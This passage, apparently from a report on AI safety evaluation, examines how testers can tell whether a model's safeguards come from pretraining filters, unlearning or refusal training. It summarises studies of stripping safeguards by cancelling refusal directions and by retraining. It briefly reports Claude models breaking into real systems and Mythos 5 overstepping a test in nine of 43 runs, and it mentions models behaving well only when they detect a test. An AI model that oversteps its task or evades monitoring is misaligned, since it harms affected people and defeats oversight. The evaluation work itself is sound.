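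If refusal training creates one direction that is easy to cancel, a developer might get a sturdier safeguard by starting safety training earlier, during pretraining. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this on six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights. Some versions were pretrained only on text that a classifier had rated safe, and others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, labels marking harmful content, or example refusals. The team gave these six versions and four widely used open-weight models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts each, then repeated the test with a refusal direction cancelled.

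The version that combined every measure still refused most harmful prompts after the edit and changed the least of the six. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused the most before the edit but answered many harmful prompts afterwards. Among the ordinary models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none.

The researchers conclude that refusal-only training is the most fragile. They didn't test this directly, because none of their SmolLM2 versions added refusals alone. Adding refusals to the rewritten text made the model more robust. The results better fit the broader claim that a safeguard is harder to remove when it depends on several kinds of training.

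A safeguard that survives the edit did not necessarily come from pretraining. Qwen3 kept all its refusals, but the study doesn't show that pretraining was the reason, and the edit may have missed the direction that matters in Qwen3. The samples are also small. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Agnihotri and colleagues also counted refusals without grading the answers, and a small model can stop refusing without giving useful answers.

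#### Traces of unlearning

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may contain evidence that the knowledge was removed. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to distinguish unlearned models from ordinary ones. It was over 90% accurate even when the prompts had nothing to do with the removed subject, and larger models were easier to detect. Chen and colleagues report in their conference poster that the traces were clearer in the model's internal activity than in its text. A detector built for the unlearning method RMU on one model also worked well on others, so a tester may not need the developer's copy of the model from before unlearning.

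This is unusual evidence, because it could help show that a gap arose in post-training and not from filtering the pretraining data. A recovery test can't do that if the ability never returns. But a flag from the detector is weaker than 90% sounds. Suppose one open-weight model in 20 has undergone unlearning and the detector is right 90% of the time about both kinds. Of the models it flags, the share that really are unlearned is

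(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

or about one in three. A clean result also means little if the developer used a method the classifier wasn't trained on.

#### Before and after post-training

Many developers publish the base model alongside the finished one. If comparing the two shows that an ability disappeared in post-training, the tester can then ask whether post-training removed it or only suppressed it.

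Jain and colleagues tested for suppressed abilities with probes, which are small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. They trained probes to detect plot twists in a model that had seen twists in pretraining and in one that hadn't, to learn how well probes do when the ability is present and when it is absent. In models gently fine-tuned to stop writing twists, the probes did nearly as well as in the model that had the ability. They did somewhat worse after stronger fine-tuning, which may have removed part of the ability.

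Tests of a base model can miss abilities it has, because the model only continues text. It may fail a quiz because of the format, even if its weights contain the answers. Post-training will then seem to have created an ability that it only made usable.

Post-training can also suppress an earlier safeguard. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied two small models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of one set of dangerous requests, much more often than ordinary models of the same families. When the researchers disabled neurons associated with reasoning, harmful answers became much rarer, while disabling a random fifth of the neurons made no difference. Changing the prompt also reduced harmful answers. These results suggest that the reasoning training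 had suppressed the models' safety training rather than erased it. A tester who sees such a model comply with a harmful request therefore can't assume that nobody trained it to refuse.

### When nothing comes back

A model may pass a tampering test only because the tester didn't try hard enough, so a pass doesn't prove that the ability is absent, even if the developer presents it that way. The history of TAR is a strong reason to take this possibility seriously.

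*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to stay robust under the rigorous testing its developers had considered. They ran 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of these five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. In the original tests, two of the three attacks failed completely, and the third brought the model's score on hazardous biology back only to about 45%. In the best new run of each attack, the score was over 60%, close to that of the original Llama 3. For an earlier version of TAR, changing only the prompt format raised the score from about 25% to over 45%.

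Qi and colleagues also found that some attacks had failed because TAR made the first few steps of retraining unstable, which damaged the model before it could recover anything. When they retrained it more steadily, the model recovered most of its biology knowledge. The failed attacks had therefore shown only that the retraining had gone wrong.

The developers' headline figure hid some of this because it was an average. Most of the 28 attacks were variations on the same one, and two that used a different kind of fine-tuning largely broke the defence. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result matters much more than the average. The safeguard also badly damaged the model. Its score on school-level maths problems fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often wrote nonsense in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Someone who looked only at the hazardous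 questions would have mistaken this general breakdown for successful removal of the hazardous knowledge.

Chance can also change which defence looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, after retraining both in the same way with three random seeds (numbers that set the order of examples and other chance details). RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 (lower is better), while BECON's stayed between 24.57 and 27.47. BECON did better on average, but a test using only the first seed would have favoured RepNoise.

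A tester needs repeated runs to detect an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack works in a third of runs, a single attempt misses it 67% of the time, and five attempts all miss it 13% of the time. Even after five failures in a row, the attack's success rate could be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 10% would take 29 failures in a row.

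Adequate effort also means showing that the procedure can recover an ability known to be suppressed, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays, because repeating a bad test won't help. Testers should adapt their methods to the particular defence and ask questions in several formats. They should also check that the model still works in general. *TamperBench* (2026) includes this check in a shared set of tests by measuring ordinary ability alongside harmfulness. Testers should try methods other than retraining too, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can alter its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

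Even then, the tester will have shown only that certain methods failed within a certain budget. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could likewise state which methods the testers used, how much training they allowed and how many times they tried. Testers could then reasonably say that an ability is probably absent if strong methods repeatedly fail to recover it from a working model but succeed on a model with a known suppressed ability. A recovery ratio close to 1 would increase confidence. These results would not show that the developer's data filter caused the ability to be absent.

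Developers seem to publish few results of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found nothing in public disclosures to suggest that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Anyone can download and retrain Llama 2 and Llama 3, but according to Che and colleagues, Meta didn't mention tampering in its published accounts of their safety testing.

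## Training models with and without the material

A tampering test can suggest that a model never learned something, but it can't show why. Finding out what a filter contributed requires pretraining two models that differ only in the filter and comparing them, with the unfiltered model as the control. Very few people outside the large companies have done this, because it means training both models from scratch.

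### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues published in August 2025 and revised for a conference in 2026, is the most thorough public trial of this kind. The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text with a larger share of science and example questions. They used all of the text for one model. For the others, they removed the documents that a filter had flagged and used a little of the remaining text twice to keep the total the same. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

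The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on threat-related biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. A small classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. Building and running both stages used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

The team tried a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the term list caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 35 million) and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter was identical in pretraining, but in midtraining it also used the classifier and removed only 4.96% of the documents. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

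The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test from the previous section. Always picking the longest answer on this test scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The team therefore set aside 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, and reported scores on the remaining 868 separately. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

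| | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |

On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The team also used a harder format, in which the prompt omits the options and the score depends on which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance, though the unfiltered model got only 36.3%. The filtered models' remaining advantage in the multiple-choice format may come from general biology that the filters left in, or from tricks for ruling out wrong options.

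The filters did little damage to the model's other abilities. With the weak filter, the model scored one point lower on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and slightly higher on three tests of common sense and reading. The team also checked whether the filter had merely deprived the model of practice at multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Each model gained about two points on the biology test, so the gap between them stayed the same.

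#### Ten thousand steps of retraining

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the collection of papers that the test questions were drawn from. This training ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far longer than in earlier studies of this kind. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Before any retraining, the resulting model showed slightly less knowledge of the subject on multiple-choice questions than the filtered models did. A little retraining returned it to the unfiltered model's level. It also recovered quickly when the team retrained it on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the removed biology, whereas the filtered models gained nothing from them.

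The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a small company or a determined hobbyist could easily do it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that an attacker would find it harder to get good text, noting that the WMDP collections and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. That argument is reasonable for lone amateurs but weaker for a well-funded group or anyone who can download a suitable collection.

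### What got past the filter

The team wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right summary in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking prevented this improvement, and a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either safeguard alone. But when the team first retrained the models and then supplied the summaries, every defence failed.

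In the original paper, O'Brien and colleagues played down the risk from search tools, because a person who can give a model a search tool can also use it directly. This argument was fair for chatbots in mid-2025, but it is much less convincing for agents that can find the relevant papers, work through them and carry out a long series of tasks based on them. An open-weight model that lacks certain facts but reasons well about them may still greatly help someone who has the facts. For such models, filtering is best treated as one layer of protection.

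The team also tried replacing dangerous knowledge with false knowledge. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with the facts changed, and mixed these versions into the midtraining data. This often *raised* scores on the biology test. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

The models were small and only moderately knowledgeable. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full test, while Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights and far more training, scored 72.4%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model. A much more capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. Models of this size can't do that well enough for anyone to test it. The error bars come from repeated attacks, so they don't show how much two pretraining runs might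 differ by chance.

### Bigger models and finer filters

Anthropic published a similar trial in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with little or no loss of general abilities. The tests differ too much to compare that third with the half in *Deep Ignorance*, but two teams using different filters both found that filtering reduced harmful knowledge, which is reassuring.

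In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect changes with size. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. They also questioned the practice of filtering whole documents, because an article about farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, they left these tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. In another, they replaced them with a placeholder.

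They express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for replacing tokens, so the largest token-filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria in a free-text answer.

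An attacker wouldn't need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge, though, because that figure comes from comparing pretraining runs, and an attacker starts with a finished model that already handles language and general biology. Filtering leaves larger models further behind in medicine, but when Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical papers, the larger ones needed less retraining, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with the unfiltered model.

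Developers also have to decide whether they can do without the filtered data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer with enough computing power and a limited supply of text may do best without any filtering. It studies filters that remove low-quality text, not dangerous text. Still, a company that keeps low-quality text because every page helps would probably find it harder to justify discarding 8% of its documents for safety, particularly if more than half of those were harmless. Finer filters reduce the loss of useful material. In Rathi and Radford's tests, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medical ability.

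### Knowledge in a removable part

A filter can't remove documents it doesn't recognise. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by letting the model learn the unwanted subject in a part of the network they can later delete.

The team reserves a small share of the weights in each layer. When the model trains on text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the team turns the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a confident label can change any of the weights. After training, the team sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled biology text also tends to change mainly the reserved weights, because the model already handles biology there. A biology document that the labelling misses therefore does less harm than one that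 an ordinary filter misses.

In a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues' method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same level of general knowledge. It also made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the method, found that ordinary data filtering resisted retraining best. Shilov and colleagues' version resisted retraining as well as their strictest filter did.

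This safeguard is hard to assign to one location because it has two steps. Pretraining puts the biology knowledge in a known place in the model, and a later deletion removes it. Thieves who copied the model before the deletion would get that knowledge too. A developer could also deliberately keep the complete version for vetted customers. The claim "our model never learned this" would then be only loosely true of the public release.

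### Telling a filtered model from a suppressed one

Shilov and colleagues also retrained their models on biology until each predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section, needed 13 million tokens. A model pretrained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one pretrained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million.

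Suppose a tester receives the first two models without labels and uses the third as the comparison model. The recovery ratios, measured in tokens instead of steps, are:

- 13 / 92 ≈ 0.14 for the unlearned model
- 85 / 92 ≈ 0.92 for the filtered model

The tester would correctly conclude that the first had already learned biology and the second mostly hadn't. But the answer depends heavily on the comparison model, as Rathi and Radford's results for medicine make clear:

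| Comparison model | Ratio for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: strict article filter | 0.14 |
| Rathi and Radford: medical tokens replaced | 0.08 |
| Rathi and Radford: medical tokens visible but not trained on | 0.33 |
| Rathi and Radford: medical documents removed | 0.67 |

The last three rows describe the same unlearned model, which had trained on all the medical text. Its ratio of 0.67 against a document-filtered model would leave a tester unsure, probably because scattered medical sentences got past the document filter and the comparison model had still learned some medicine.

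The scores before retraining would also have been misleading. The unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that it had the least medical knowledge. But its errors fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually.

For a model that seems not to know about Orrel green, a tester could therefore begin by retraining it on text unrelated to dyes. If that doesn't bring the knowledge back, the tester can retrain it on texts about dyeing and compare its learning curve with those of two other models, one known to have been trained on filtered data and one known to have had the knowledge removed by unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, so testers can at least try a procedure for biology on models whose history they know.

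### Can pretraining make a model well behaved?

Some developers hope to use pretraining data to shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows, but the evidence for shaping behavior is more mixed.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues filtered harmful and toxic material from the training text of small models, among other measures. They found that a filtered model could be easier to manipulate with certain prompts than an unfiltered one, even after both had learned to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these models and got a similar result. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into answering harmful requests, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of a model complying.

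One explanation is that a model needs some exposure to toxic text to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this applies only to tendencies, not to precise facts like those in their biology tests.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this explanation. They taught their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained on placeholders instead of medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of harmless ones. It seems to have learned to decline whatever looked unfamiliar, whereas insults consist of familiar words. Filtered models were poor, however, at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wanted a model to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious diseases would struggle to teach it the difference. The model trained with whole documents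 removed generalised badly and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

Adding text to the training data may work better than removing it. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-weight models with different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about AI behaving well lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while extra documents about AI behaving badly raised it. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

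#### Why good behaviour is harder to trace

The trial by Tice and colleagues used matched models, so it can support a claim about pretraining. An outsider with only one finished model is in a much weaker position than someone testing whether a model lacks particular knowledge.

A model that hasn't learned the recipe for Orrel green can't give it, whatever the prompt. But almost any capable model can write a convincing lie, because it has learned from novels, court reports and history books. The tester therefore has to estimate how often the model would deceive in situations nobody has tried, rather than check whether it can. A model may also behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

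Recovery curves don't help much either. Retraining on a few examples can make a model ruder or more obedient, because the model already knows how to write in both styles. If bad behaviour appears after ten examples, the retraining may have uncovered an old tendency or created a new one. Testers can't tell which happened by holding some facts back, as they can with historical dates, because a tendency, old or new, carries over from one case to the next.

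Good behaviour can also come from later training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well improved conduct in situations quite unlike the training examples. Tice and colleagues put much the same kinds of text into pretraining. Someone who sees a model behave well in unfamiliar situations therefore can't tell which stage of training caused it. To support the claim that pretraining made a model well behaved, a developer would need to pretrain a second model without such text, give both models the same post-training, and test them on situations that neither stage covered.

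### Three claims about real models

#### gpt-oss

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. According to their model card, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, with a focus on hazardous biological knowledge, and reused filters from GPT-4o. This is more specific than what OpenAI disclosed about Astra. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that no developer reporting such filtering, including OpenAI, has described its methods, how much data it removed, or exactly how the filtering affected the model's abilities.

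OpenAI also tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if malicious users retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. For biology, they let it browse the web. The trained model still scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company hadn't placed in its "High" risk category. It scored slightly higher than other open-weight models in biology but didn't substantially extend what such models could do.

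This was a sensible way to decide whether to release the weights, and few developers have published anything like it. But it can't show whether the pretraining filter worked. Nobody outside OpenAI has an unfiltered gpt-oss to compare with, so the low biology scores could be due to the filter, the model's size or many other differences from o3. The model could also use its web access to look up whatever the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues add that the published study is difficult to compare with other retraining tests because it doesn't give the number of examples or training steps.

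#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights. A reader could easily assume Moonshot had kept hacking material out of the training data.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model. Anything K3 learned about hacking in pretraining was therefore in the weights that Moonshot started from. If K3.1 Pro is worse than K3 at writing exploits, a pretraining filter can't be the reason, because the two models had the same pretraining, so Moonshot must have suppressed the ability in post-training. Alternatively, "reduced" may mean that K3.1 Pro is weaker than it would have been if Moonshot had included exploit-writing in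 the extra post-training. In that case, K3.1 Pro could be as good at writing exploits as K3.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) commends Moonshot for describing the reduction frankly but notes that outsiders couldn't check the figures until the company released the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. With the weights of both models, a tester could compare their scores and then retrain K3.1 Pro on ordinary programming tasks. A quick return to K3's level would point to suppression.

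#### Evo 2

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, models DNA instead of human language. Its developers trained it on genomes from across the tree of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. They reported that the model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended.

Because the weights are public, outside groups could test how durable the gap was. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), by James Black and colleagues, found that further training restored some of the missing ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), by Boyi Wei and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion and found some relevant information in the model's internal activity without retraining.

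The developers' claim about their data may still be accurate. Living things share much of their biology, so a model can learn something about an excluded group from the remaining genomes. Shared biology also complicates the retraining test, because training on some of the excluded viruses would teach a model about their relatives. To measure how much the exclusion achieved, researchers would need a second Evo 2 trained without the exclusion, which few people would want anyone to build.

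### Guessing what was in the training data

Outsiders could instead try to check directly whether a particular document was in the training data, using methods called membership inference. The simplest method measures how well a model predicts the document, since models tend to be a little better at predicting text they have trained on.

With large language models, the difference is usually too small to be useful. Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods on models with public training data in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. A large model typically trains on billions of documents and sees each only about once, which leaves little trace. Many documents outside the training data also closely resemble documents in it. Some earlier methods had seemed to work because the outside documents used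 to test them were newer, so they could succeed by detecting a text's date.

Suppose a method flags 6% of documents that were in the training data and 5% of those that weren't (these numbers are invented). A tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the page with the Orrel recipe was in the data, runs the method, and gets no flag. The chance is now

(0.5 × 0.94) / (0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.497

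or 49.7%. The test has told the tester almost nothing. Even a perfect method would settle the matter only for that one page, and the recipe might have been on another.

Jie Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To trust a flag, a tester has to know how often the method would flag the same document if the model had never trained on it. Measuring that requires a second model trained in the same way but without the document, and outsiders don't have one. Comparing the document with others is a poor substitute because no one can be sure the others are similar enough.

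They do identify some sounder evidence. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its data. A website owner can also prepare a test in advance. Suppose the dyers of Orrel put a long random number on their recipe page and keep a record of how they drew it. Later they ask the model to rate the real number against 999 others drawn in the same way. If the model had never trained on the page, the real number would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. A first-place ranking would therefore be strong evidence against a developer's claim to have excluded the page.

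If the number doesn't stand out, however, the dyers can't conclude that the developer kept its promise, because the model may have trained on the page without memorising the number. Unless they can inspect the data or obtain a cryptographic proof of what went into training, outsiders can more easily catch a false claim of exclusion than confirm a true one.

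## Inspection by evaluators with privileged access

A developer could remove many of these obstacles by letting a trusted outsider test versions of its model that the public never sees. The most informative procedure would be a layer-removal audit, in which an evaluator asks four versions the same questions: the base model, the helpful-only model, the post-trained model with its filters off, and the full product. Each version differs from the next by roughly one layer, so the evaluator can see which layer lowers the score.

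### A worked audit

Suppose the dyers of Orrel have secret recipes for a green, a blue and a red dye, and a developer promises that its chatbot will reveal none of them. An evaluator asks each version of the chatbot 200 questions about each recipe. These invented figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | Green | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55 | 3 | 58 |
| Helpful-only model | 80 | 4 | 82 |
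| Post-trained model, filters off | 20 | 3 | 78 |
| Full product | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The safeguards differ across the three recipes, though someone with only the chat app would conclude that the developer protects them all equally well. Refusal training lowers the green score from 80% to 20%, and the filters remove another 18 points. Refusal training has almost no effect on the red score, so the promise depends on a filter, and thieves who copied the weights could get the recipe. No version can give the blue recipe, and the differences of a point or two in that column are small enough to be chance.

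Base models often fail questions they have the knowledge to answer, so the base model's lower scores than the helpful-only model on green and red don't show that post-training taught the recipes. The helpful-only score is the better estimate of what the weights contain. Testing the base model is still useful because it can reveal unlearning. If it had scored 58% on blue while the helpful-only model scored 4%, some step of post-training must have suppressed the recipe, and the evaluator would know to try retraining.

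So far, the evaluator can say only that the blue recipe seems to be absent. To attribute that to a pretraining filter, the evaluator would also need to search the training data or test a matched model trained without the filter, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

### When layers overlap

Reporting that refusal training contributes 60 points for green and the filters contribute 18 would be misleading. The problem would show up if the evaluator also tested a fifth version, the helpful-only model with the filters on.

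| Green recipe | Filters off | Filters on |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 80 | 8 |
| Model trained to refuse | 20 | 2 |

Filters lower the score by 18 points on a model already trained to refuse, but by 72 points on one that isn't. Refusal training lowers it by 60 points without filters and by only 6 with them. A company could truthfully quote whichever figure suited it for either layer. The figures differ because both layers stop many of the same requests, so together they lower the score by 78 points, not the 132 that adding 72 and 60 would suggest.

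Evaluators can divide the credit by averaging each layer's contribution over the two orders in which the layers could have been added, which economists call the Shapley value. Refusal training then gets (60 + 6) / 2 = 33 points and the filters get (18 + 72) / 2 = 45, which add up to 78. But the average doesn't show that either layer alone would stop most requests, so publishing all four scores seems better.

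The four scores also show whether the layers fail together. Refusal training lets through a quarter of the correct answers (20 / 80) and the filters let through a tenth (8 / 80). If they fail independently, the product should score

80 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 2

which it does. If the product had scored 7, nearly all the correct answers that got past the filters (7 of every 8) would have got past the training too, perhaps because the developer built both from the same examples. Each layer would then add much less protection to the other than its score on its own suggests.

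Real products are more complicated. Rathi and Radford found that filtering the pretraining data could make refusal training work better, so part of the drop between the helpful-only and post-trained versions may be due to pretraining. If a product falls back to a weaker model, some of the correct answers in the bottom row come from that model. Filters that monitor a model's internal activity may also work badly on the helpful-only version, because the developer trained those filters on different internal patterns.

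### What evaluators have been able to test

No developer seems to have published all four scores for one dangerous subject, but outside evaluators get access to some of the versions. Anthropic says outside evaluators test its models with and without harmlessness training, the part of post-training that includes training to refuse. That would cover the two middle versions.

Cyber evaluators usually get the post-trained model with its filters off. Anthropic calls this standard practice in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because a contractor had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but still had their safety training. Readers of news reports about models running "without safeguards"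 can easily assume the models had no safety training either.

#### The UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in much the same state, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and the cyber safeguards that ship with Fable 5 were off.

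Whatever training Anthropic had given Mythos 5 about staying within a task didn't prevent these actions. The result doesn't show whether Fable's classifiers would have stopped them. The institute could find out by repeating the 43 runs on a sealed network with the classifiers on.

The institute has also tested safeguards directly. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported bypassing the safeguards of every system it tested, although one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Effort is a sensible measure of how strong a product's safeguards are as a whole, but it doesn't show which layer improved.

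Anthropic says government testers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong during the export-control episode in June. The testers came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and says it will share new safeguards for independent testing. If it also gives these partners the model with the safeguards off, they could measure how much the filters contribute.

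#### METR

When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that were not in the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, which may show whether a model failed at a task or decided not to try.

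METR (2026) had much less access when it tested Mythos 5 before the model's release in June. It used the API and a small amount of private information from Anthropic, and ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR therefore couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests measured the model's abilities and did not cover its safeguards.

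In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in the company's offices on its equipment. Anthropic also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and says there that it wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as the company does.

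### Low risk, but for which reason?

METR's most useful finding about safeguards came from a review in which it didn't test any. Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, which covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) was low. Anthropic argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

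In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

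This finding is about attribution, because the reviewers accept the company's conclusion but give a different cause for it. A simplified formula shows why the cause matters:

risk = chance the model is able to cause the harm × chance it tries if able × chance the safeguards fail if it tries

Suppose these chances are 1%, 20% and 50% (all invented), so the risk is 0.1%. An evaluator who knew only the first number could still say that the risk was at most 1%. Then suppose the next model has a 60% chance of being able to cause the harm, while its training and safeguards are equally good. The risk is now 6%, which is 60 times higher, and an evaluator who knew only the first number could say only that it was at most 60%.

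A model's limited ability also isn't a safeguard in the usual sense, because nobody added it. A developer trying to build more capable models should expect this protection to disappear.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to notice the mistake.

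Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal report. Their attribution is an expert judgement, because they didn't switch a safeguard off and measure what happened. A layer-removal audit would be stronger evidence.

METR's later work suggests that the protection provided by models' limited ability may already be weakening. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of the same report about AI speeding up AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July.

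### How privileged tests can mislead

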